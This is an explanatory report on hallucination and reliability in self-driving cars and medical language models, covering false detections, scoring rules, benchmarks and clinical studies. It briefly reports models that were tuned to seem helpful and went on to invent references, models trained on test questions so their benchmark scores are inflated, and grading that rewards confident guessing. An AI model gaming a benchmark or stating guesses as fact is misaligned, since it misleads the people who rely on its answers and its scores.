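# Judging whether an AI system can be trusted with high-stakes decisions: hallucination, scenario testing and reliability benchmarks

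## What hallucination, reliability and trust mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can produce a false output with the same confidence as a correct one. Researchers commonly call such an output a hallucination. Hallucinations matter most where people or machines act on the output before anyone checks it, as in automated driving and clinical care.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone on a private test track. The safety driver, who was on board to take over if the car did something dangerous, blamed the cone. But the researchers had fitted the car's software with an add-on that displays which familiar situation the software is responding to, and the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped,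 although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place.

In experiments reported by The Decoder, Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues asked models that interpret images about pictures without supplying any. All the leading models they tested confidently described visual details and gave plausible reasons for their descriptions. In a hospital, if an upload failed without warning, such a model could fluently describe a chest X-ray it never received.

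A decision is high-stakes when an error can do severe harm, the harm is hard to reverse and there is little time to check. Driving and medicine meet these conditions to different degrees. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described a car braking by itself from 80 miles an hour to about 40 "almost instantly", on a clear day on an interstate. A car at 80 miles an hour covers about 36 metres a second, so neither its driver nor the one behind has time to check anything. A clinician often has more time, but a model that adds a false area of activity to a PET scan (an image of where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer) can lead to the wrong treatment, including surgery that can't be undone.

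### How the outputs come about

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text one piece at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, write the quantity that training pushes upwards as

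log p(s | x) = Σ log p(σᵢ | x, σᵢ₋ₖ … σᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, s is the whole output, σᵢ is its i-th token, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the k tokens before it. No term in the formula stands for truth. True sentences score well to the extent that they resemble the training text, and so do false ones.

A typical driving system has four stages, each feeding the next. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a list of objects with positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next. Planning chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. In the car that stopped at the cone, the planner generated candidate paths, scored each by how closely it resembled human driving, and chose the one with the highest score. It had learned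 to score paths from 80 hours of expert driving.

An error at any stage carries through to later stages, because each uses the previous stage's output as the state of the road. At the cone, the evidence suggested that the error arose in the planner, which had apparently matched the scene to training examples of approaching a stopped vehicle. This diagnosis is uncertain because the add-on's labels had a precision of only 23 per cent on test data, meaning that most of the situations it named were wrong. But the modified planner's final choice depended only on those labels, so a wrong label still explains a wrong stop.

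Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that chatbots and self-driving cars share the same basic principles, since each makes a statistical guess at the next word or the next steering input. The comparison captures how much both depend on their training examples, but it leaves out that a car keeps measuring the road as it drives, whereas a chatbot with no documents to consult has only the prompt and what it learned in training.

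### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is an output that is presented as fact but has no basis in the input or the real world. Researchers usually classify hallucinations by what they contradict.

Some contradict the world. Asked for evidence about a drug, a model might describe a trial that never took place. The technical literature calls this a failure of factuality, or an extrinsic hallucination. Others contradict the material the user supplied, which is a failure of faithfulness, or an intrinsic hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article stating that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of that article claiming that the regulator rejected it. (The pairs of terms overlap rather than match exactly, and authors vary in how they use them.)

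The distinction matters for test design because the two kinds need different checks. A reviewer can catch an unfaithful summary using only the original document, but needs a source outside the conversation to catch a false claim about the world. A summary can also pass one check and fail the other. If a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats the allergy is faithful to the record but false.

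Supplied material includes images. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Seeing or guessing?* (2026) applies "hallucination" to descriptions of objects that are absent from the picture or inconsistent with it. Its detection tool, the Prelim Attention Score, helps show whether the model based a statement on the image or on its own earlier text. Asadi and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for false details within a valid frame of reference and call the description of a missing image a "mirage". That distinction is reasonable for studying the mechanism, but a clinician who sees only the finished description cannot tell which of the two it is, which seems a good reason to count both as hallucinations.

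Chakraborty and colleagues widen the term to cover decisions. They count as a hallucination any plausible-looking output that breaks a constraint, departs from the behaviour wanted in actual use, or is unrelated to the task. Their example is a driving assistant that recommends a closed petrol station, plots a route against the flow of traffic, and then reports pedestrians who are not there. The wider definition is useful because plans, like statements, can be baseless. But it also groups bad plans, such as the route against traffic, with false statements. If every unwanted output is a hallucination, calling something one no longer helps an investigator work out where to look for the fault.

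### False detections in driving

When a perception system reports an object that is not there, the error is called a false detection, though some engineers also call it a hallucination. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) justify the word partly by analogy with language models and partly from psychology, where a hallucination is a perception with no outside stimulus that has the same force and clarity as a real one. Similarly, a vehicle's planner can receive a phantom lorry in the same form as a real one. This use of the word is closer to the medical meaning than the chatbot use is, because language models have no senses.

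Nascimento and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly than the psychological definition allows. Their six types include missed detections and delayed information, but a car's failure to register a pedestrian is hardly a perception without a stimulus. *Situational perception in distracted driving* likewise counts omitted hazards along with invented ones. It is better to keep missed and phantom objects apart, because a car fails to brake for the first and brakes needlessly for the second.

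False detections and invented text also differ in their causes. Invented text can be just a likely continuation with no fact behind it, while a false detection often starts with something physical. Nascimento and colleagues describe how an insect landed on a rear camera and the software that assembles the all-round view drew a giant fly blocking the surroundings. A shadow on the road can have a similar effect, according to Cummings. Training also plays a part in false detections. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that perception systems remain prone to over-confident predictions on rare events or unfamiliar data.

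Investigators have more evidence to check when a hallucination has a physical cause. A second sensor may give a different reading, the next few video frames may show an empty road, and engineers can review a recording afterwards. With text, investigators can compare the output with the source document or an outside reference, or ask the model several times and look for contradictions.

A second sensor only helps if the software uses its data. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus. By Cruise's account, reported by Cummings, a faulty model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that located it correctly. This is about as close as driving comes to an unfaithful summary, where the output contradicts a correct answer in the input. In the traffic cone case, an extra sensor would probably not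 have helped, because the mistake seems to have arisen after the sensors had collected their data. The team found the mistake by reading the planner's internal labels and moving the cone.

### Reliability and trustworthiness

A system that never hallucinated could still be unreliable. The wider question is how to ensure that AI models and systems are reliable and trustworthy. It is one of twelve questions for AI researchers written by delegates at the first Singapore Conference on AI, and was published as the conference's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*. The conference brought together 42 experts from academia, industry and government in December 2023, according to its *About SCAI* page.

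The delegates define reliability as consistently meeting a well-defined set of requirements, including in new or changing environments. For example, a self-driving car should meet a stated standard of speed and stability in different weather and traffic, and a medical language model should give accurate and current information. Calling a system reliable means little without stating the requirements it should meet.

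Trustworthiness includes the relation between a system and the people who use it. The delegates treat reliability as necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. The requirement the system meets has to be right for the user's circumstances, and its behaviour has to make sense to that user. For example, a self-driving car that drives unlike a human may lose people's trust even if it meets its performance standard. Fairness and resistance to attack also matter.

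The test-track study provides an illustration, though that was not its purpose. Kenny and colleagues also tested whether their car would stop for a cyclist, and it did so reliably. Yet the probability on the "Close to cyclist" display stayed below 1 per cent throughout, and the driver grew wary and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. The driver was right to be wary. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner's configuration left out cyclists, and it was choosing paths that would have ended in a collision. A separate emergency system had been applying the brakes. Someone who knew this would have trusted the car less, even though a count of safe stops would have shown that it met its requirement.

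The delegates want test specifications that are standardised, reproducible and lightweight, and also as close as possible to the real task. They want tests to cover bias as well as average accuracy and, where appropriate, to include actual users. These goals conflict, because the more closely a test resembles a night shift on a particular ward, the harder it is for another laboratory to repeat cheaply. The delegates name standard benchmarks as a key sign of progress, but they also want established ways of producing new ones, because developers can fit their systems to any fixed test.

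The delegates also proposed a set of principles called "Design for Reliability", for building systems to meet specifications "that go beyond statistical performance". The methods they list include ways for a system to estimate its own uncertainty, cope with unfamiliar inputs and communicate the limits of its knowledge. Statistics are still needed, because testers can only judge a system's stated uncertainty by comparing many of its answers with the facts. The delegates did not claim to have shown that such design works. The foreword to *The SCAI Questions* describes the texts as a best effort over three days and "certainly not final".

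Standard tests are still largely missing. Katie Driggs-Campbell, who co-wrote the survey on hallucination in decision-making, said in February 2026 that no agreed test exists to validate how safe driverless cars are compared with human drivers (Grainger College of Engineering, 2026). Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a report launched that May that makes a similar complaint about AI products in general. Resaro sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the complaint, but it is consistent with what Driggs-Campbell said about cars.

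### Averages, scenarios and benchmarks

Aggregate performance is an average over many cases, such as accuracy, hallucination rate or crashes per mile. Cummings put Waymo's robotaxis at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles between late 2021 and late 2023, compared with 224 non-fatal crashes for human drivers off the interstates. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reported these figures and noted that the difference was not statistically significant.

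A scenario test puts the system in a described situation, with starting conditions, events and a standard for acceptable behaviour. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings describes a test in which cars in automatic mode, with no hands on the wheel, approached an inflatable dummy on a test track at 40 miles an hour. To meet the standard, the cars had to detect the dummy as a pedestrian. Her team ran the test a couple of hundred times and concluded that one system now on the market cannot reliably do this. Judging reliability takes repeated runs, because a single successful run shows only that the car can detect the dummy.

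A reliability benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, designed to show whether a system meets a requirement consistently. One example is RoboEval, which Hu and colleagues published in 2024 and Chakraborty and colleagues describe in their survey. A language model writes a robot program from an instruction in plain language, and the benchmark checks whether the program carries out the task with its steps in the required order. It then repeats the test with the same instruction in several wordings to see whether the results change.

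*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks and criticises the field for relying too heavily on accuracy and on fixed tests that are a poor guide to performance in changing conditions. It also warns that some models are trained on the test questions, which inflates their scores. In practice, scenario testing and benchmarking overlap, because a benchmark can consist entirely of scenarios and still report its result as one average.

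Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year and that demands for perfection are delaying them. This argument relies on totals across the whole population. Nascimento and colleagues object that aggregate measures hide particular failures and their consequences. Their objection is the main reason to give more weight to how a system behaves in specific, dangerous situations.

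## Why language models hallucinate and how often

Language models hallucinate for two main reasons, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Training on text leaves a model unable to tell some true statements from false ones of the same form, and most tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over saying "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

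### Facts that follow no pattern

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge collection of text, and post-training then adjusts how it responds, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in the collection were true.

Their proof compares generating statements with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half the statements in this task come from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do the task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The two tasks are then linked by

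err ≥ 2 × err(IIV) − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err(IIV) is its error rate on Is-It-Valid, |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. The factor of two comes from how the task weights errors. If the model mistakes a false statement for a valid one, it must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will generate the statement at least that often. Is-It-Valid presents the same statement with only half that probability.

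The two subtracted terms are usually small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so errors far outnumber valid statements. The δ term is the gap between the total probability the model gives statements above the threshold and their frequency in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if a gap remained, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the fit. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors but would have a large δ, since most training text consists of people stating things.

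A model's error rate on Is-It-Valid depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training text. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing from the training text by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. They build on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of a sample that was seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The errors need not fall on the facts that appeared once, which are used only to estimate how many others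 never appeared.

The exact bound subtracts δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that 20 per cent, where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 19 per cent with a billion, so the simple version of the rule is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

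By the same reasoning, a medical model should be less accurate about the year of a minor trial, or the trade name of a drug sold in one country, than about how insulin lowers blood sugar. Thousands of texts explain how insulin works, so a model that doesn't learn it from one text can still learn it from others.

Some errors have different causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens (D/EEP/SEE/K), not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and can make mistakes on questions unlike anything in it.

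### How training and scoring reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the result depends on what developers reward. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, describe how developers trained models to do better on tests that scored only how coherent or helpful an answer seemed. The models also produced baseless references, links and factual claims.

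Scoring by accuracy creates a similar incentive. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" could still score below a passable answer that contained hallucinations.

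They propose a different rule. Each question comes with a stated confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens at 60 per cent confidence.

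| Scoring | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (t = 0) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual test, counts abstentions separately from errors, and its results show how much the rule can matter. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, compares two of the company's models on the test. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent.

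o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, however, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Under this scoring, both would have done better by never answering. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for every question to state the threshold, and they want the large, established tests to adopt this practice. They think separate hallucination tests would achieve little while every other leaderboard rewarded guessing. This part of their explanation is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result, though the incentive follows directly from the arithmetic.

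"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also says that penalties should reflect real harm, but calls this impractical for general tests because harm varies with the application and its users. A hospital choosing a system for one task can rank the possible errors by harm, decide how many useful answers one wrong answer would cancel, and set the confidence threshold t to match.

Letting a model search the web or a document collection reduces hallucinations, but accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Searching also doesn't help much with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

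### Signals of uncertainty inside a model

A model can abstain sensibly only if something in its computation indicates whether its answer is likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), showing that a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, help predict whether its answer is accurate.

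The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can also indicate how likely those answers are to be right. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70 per cent probability were right about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred responses.

More computation before answering may help a model use these signals. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer on a question, abstained more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that the extra reasoning might let the o1 models recognise when they didn't know an answer, but a count of abstentions can't show what caused them.

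A signal that predicts errors can prevent them only if it affects the response. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were a sign of uncertainty, yet each reply stated a definite date. Methods for detecting doubtful answers look for such signs from outside the model or in its activations.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several researchers have offered proofs that hallucination is unavoidable. Cossio relies on one such proof, from *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu and colleagues, to argue that language models can't safely make critical decisions without outside aids such as knowledge bases or human control.

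Xu and colleagues assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. They list all the models in some large class, at every stage of training, and all the possible questions. They then choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from the one model 1 gives, the answer to question 2 differs from the one model 2 gives, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. A longer version of the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

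The proof shows that for any given set of models, some possible world would make them hallucinate. It does not show that actual medicine or geography is such a world, and infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all questions. The proof also allows only one correct answer per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the constructed answer is anything else. But a model that says it doesn't know has not presented anything false as fact.

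An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) covers models that are calibrated to their training text, generate text without a prompt and cannot say "I don't know". As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the proof also does not define truth separately, because it counts any statement that the source of the training documents could produce as a "fact". For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and "I don't know" responses, but its lower bound still depends on calibration.

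A system's hallucination rate can fall below the bound if the system is not calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates if the database is correct. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

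Such a system would be far less useful than a chatbot, of course. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. For a hospital, a narrower range may be an acceptable price, and the SimpleQA results suggest that the price can sometimes be low. The more cautious model gave up two percentage points of accuracy and made 49 points fewer errors. (The models differed in other ways too, so abstention may not account for the whole difference.)

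### Current rates

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall with results for the newest models. The company reports that Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent. It does not state on its results page whether the models had web access.

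Artificial Analysis calculates these percentages by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. A rate of 11 per cent therefore means that Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 11 per cent of all its answers were wrong.

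The company also publishes accuracy and a net score, which counts wrong answers against right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, readers can use the two figures to work out roughly how often each model answered wrongly and how often it gave no answer.

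| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial answer or abstention | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | about 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | about −130 | about 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it is a poor choice where one wrong answer outweighs nine right ones. The bottom row is based on the assumption that the models would behave the same under a heavier penalty, but a model might abstain more if its instructions stated the threshold.

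A low hallucination rate can also hide a lack of knowledge. In September 2026, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1 per cent, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate that low just by abstaining whenever it doesn't have the right answer, even if it answers hardly any questions.

Scores on that earlier version rose quickly. It had 6,000 expert-level questions in fields including health and law, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. Soon after its launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, at 28 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

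By April 2026 the top net score was 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at that point, 57 per cent, but Artificial Analysis placed it third on the net score, with 20. In September GPT-6 Astra led on the net score with 44. Part of the rise reflects greater knowledge, since the best accuracy also rose ten points between April and September. Results from the October version aren't comparable with these, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and most models' scores fell.

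Developers also publish their own figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card (safety and performance report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for hard factual questions with web search off, so the model had to rely on memory. This strong 2026 model answered 60.1 per cent correctly and was unsure about 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41 per cent correctly.

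### How far the questions change the rate

These tests use deliberately hard questions, so their rates are a poor guide to what a patient would see. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (Jiang, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 24 questions of the kind that patients ask about acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. The questions included when to go to hospital and whether every patient needs antibiotics. The study appeared in August 2026, but the researchers ran the tests on 21 and 22 April, using the models' public websites with default settings.

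Each model answered each question once, giving 120 responses. Two gastroenterologists judged them without knowing which model had written each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 16 responses, or 13.3 per cent, but the rate varied widely between models. The 95 per cent confidence intervals below were calculated from the study's counts by the exact binomial method.

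| Model | Responses with a hallucination | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0 of 24 | 0–14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 0–21% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 of 24 | 0–21% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 5 of 24 | 7–42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 of 24 | 19–59% |

Zero out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that hallucinated in one answer in 20 would still produce 24 clean answers in a row about 29 per cent of the time. The intervals for GPT-5.4 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 don't overlap, so the results do separate those two models, but they can't show that GPT-5.4 Thinking is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.3. The intervals also account only for chance variation. Jiang and colleagues chose questions to balance six clinical topics, not to match how often patients ask them, so the rate in ordinary use could differ.

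The count also depends on the judges. Their initial agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The broad definition covered invented claims, unsupported certainty and recommendations that conflicted with guidelines. The gastroenterologists rated 12 of the 16 hallucinations as low severity and four as moderate. They saw some risk to patients in seven responses and rated it as low each time.

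Standard quality ratings would not have revealed the differences in hallucination. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which produced no hallucinations, had the lowest average score on DISCERN, a scale for judging health information. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored well above it and wrote the most readable answers.

Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) found far fewer hallucinations in a later study, *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*. They asked six models 36 questions in English and Chinese about osteonecrosis of the hip, in which bone tissue dies. They left web search on and finished collecting answers by 1 August 2026. Each model hallucinated in at most two of its 36 answers in each language. Across all 432 answers there were eight hallucinations, or about 2 per cent.

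Web search may explain the improvement, but the studies also differed in disease, in how they defined hallucination and in most of the models they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in both, had one hallucination in 24 answers about pancreatitis and none in 72 about the hip, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's newer model had one in 72. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol had four in 72, the most of any model in the hip study, although OpenAI's earlier model had none in the pancreatitis study. A developer's good result on one set of questions doesn't reliably carry over to its next model or to another disease.

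Norman and colleagues reached a related conclusion while building their own test. They wrote the medical questions from public sources and asked a physician only for the diagnoses. They came to think they should have brought in an expert earlier, because someone outside a field doesn't know which questions would expose a dangerous error.

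## How false outputs cause crashes in automated driving

In an automated car, the software can turn a false detection into braking before anyone inside knows that something is wrong.

### From a false detection to a rear-end collision

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a shadow on the road. The camera records a patch of dark pixels, and the detection network, which was trained on labelled images, gives the patch a high probability of being an obstacle. Tracking software then compares this detection with those from earlier video frames. If the patch keeps appearing in the same place, the software opens the same kind of track it would for a parked car, which is a running record of the object's position, size and speed.

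Every stage after the detection works as designed. The prediction stage forecasts that the object will stay where it is. The planner calculates that the car's path runs through the object and, if there is no room to steer around it or slow gently, triggers emergency braking.

When a false detection makes a car brake hard, whether a crash follows depends on the car behind. If both cars are moving at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the rear car hits the front one whenever its driver's reaction time is longer than the gap between them in seconds. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at about 30 miles an hour with a one-second gap, and the rear driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the front car stops after about 1.7 seconds and the rear car hits it at about 23 miles an hour. With a two-second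 gap they would not touch. Many false detections therefore don't appear in crash statistics, because the road behind was clear or the driver behind had left enough distance.

### When the software misses or drops an object

An automated driving system can also miss a real object, for several reasons. The detection network may give the object a score below the threshold for reporting it, or the software that combines the sensors may discard the one correct reading, as happened when a Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus. The tracker may also delete an object that has gone undetected for a few frames, such as a pedestrian passing behind a van. In each case the planner receives data showing an empty lane and keeps the car at the same speed, so the error may not become apparent until the crash.

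Waymo's cars have run into poles, gates and flooded roads, according to Cummings (2026) in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*. She points out that lidar can't sense water depth and has blind spots, especially with long, very thin objects.

### What the checks can stop, and what they cost

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, can prevent phantom detections if the sensors fail in different ways. For example, a shadow that looks solid in a camera image has no height in lidar data. Fusion can also detect objects that one sensor misses, since radar may pick up a car that the camera missed in low sun. But the designer has to choose a rule for when sensors disagree, because the car will brake for more phantoms if one sensor is enough to trigger braking and miss more real objects if two must agree.

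Tracking over time removes phantoms that last only a frame or two and keeps track of a real object while something briefly hides it. It does little to remove a phantom caused by a shadow that doesn't move. A stored map helps with fixed objects. The software can use it to recognize that a large metal object ahead is a sign above the road, or that there should be a gate where the sensors detect none. The map has no information about pedestrians, and it can be out of date.

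All of these checks can make a car brake later or make it less likely to brake. At ten frames a second, waiting for three more frames delays braking by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles an hour covers four metres. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian then hits them at about 18 miles an hour. A developer who reduces phantom braking this way prevents some rear-end collisions, mostly between cars with crumple zones and head restraints, but increases the risk to pedestrians.

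### Putting false perceptions into a simulator

In a study led by the University of São Paulo, Nascimento and colleagues measured how different perception errors affect a simulated car. The car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights and must find a gap between five cars that have right of way. The researchers inserted errors at the point where perception passes its results to the controller, so the test doesn't depend on any particular camera or network. They ran about 50 simulations for each of 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence. After discarding invalid runs, they had 9,661 runs with errors and 8,695 without.

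The inserted errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without, so the risk roughly tripled only if collisions were rare. The average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02. Nascimento and colleagues break the results down by type in their October 2025 preprint.

| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, compared with no inserted error | Average loss of distance |
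|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
| Position rotated by a misaligned camera | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
| Error in distance along the road | 1.46 times (not significant) | 1.52 m |

By these figures, missing a real vehicle is worse than detecting one that isn't there. However, the five other cars were all on the street that the automated car was crossing. No car was following it, so the simulation left out rear-end collisions, the type of crash that phantom braking is most likely to cause.

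The results also depend heavily on details of the junction. Missed and phantom detections involving the first crossing car raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while those involving the third cut them to about a quarter. When the probability of an error was 1 per cent, the odds did not change significantly, but at 50 per cent they were 8.53 times as high. The researchers chose these probabilities to cover a wide range, not to match real cars. Their ranking therefore measures how much harm each error does at this junction once it occurs, and a developer would still need to know how often each occurs on the road.

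A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of about 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. So there may be time for a short confirmation check before braking, though tests at a single simulated junction with a simplified controller can't show how long that check can safely take in a real car.

### What the 2023 crash reports show

The most quoted figures for how often each error occurs are Cummings's. She divides crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into possible false detections (50 per cent), unexpected actions by others (33 per cent), missed detections (10 per cent) and planning mistakes (7 per cent). In the first group, the self-driving car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. Cummings attributes the braking to the car detecting obstacles that weren't there, and finds the 50 per cent worrying because the figure for human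 drivers is around 30 per cent.

These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, and a share can rise because other kinds of crash became less common. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them another car hits theirs from behind. A self-driving fleet covering the same distance is also hit from behind 30 times, but has only 28 other crashes instead of 70. Its rear-end share is 52 per cent (30 of 58) rather than 30 per cent, even with no additional false detections.

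Something like this has probably happened at Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that when the rate of one type of crash falls by more than the overall rate, that type makes up a smaller share of crashes. It cites a comparison in which Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The remaining types, including rear-end crashes, then make up a larger share.

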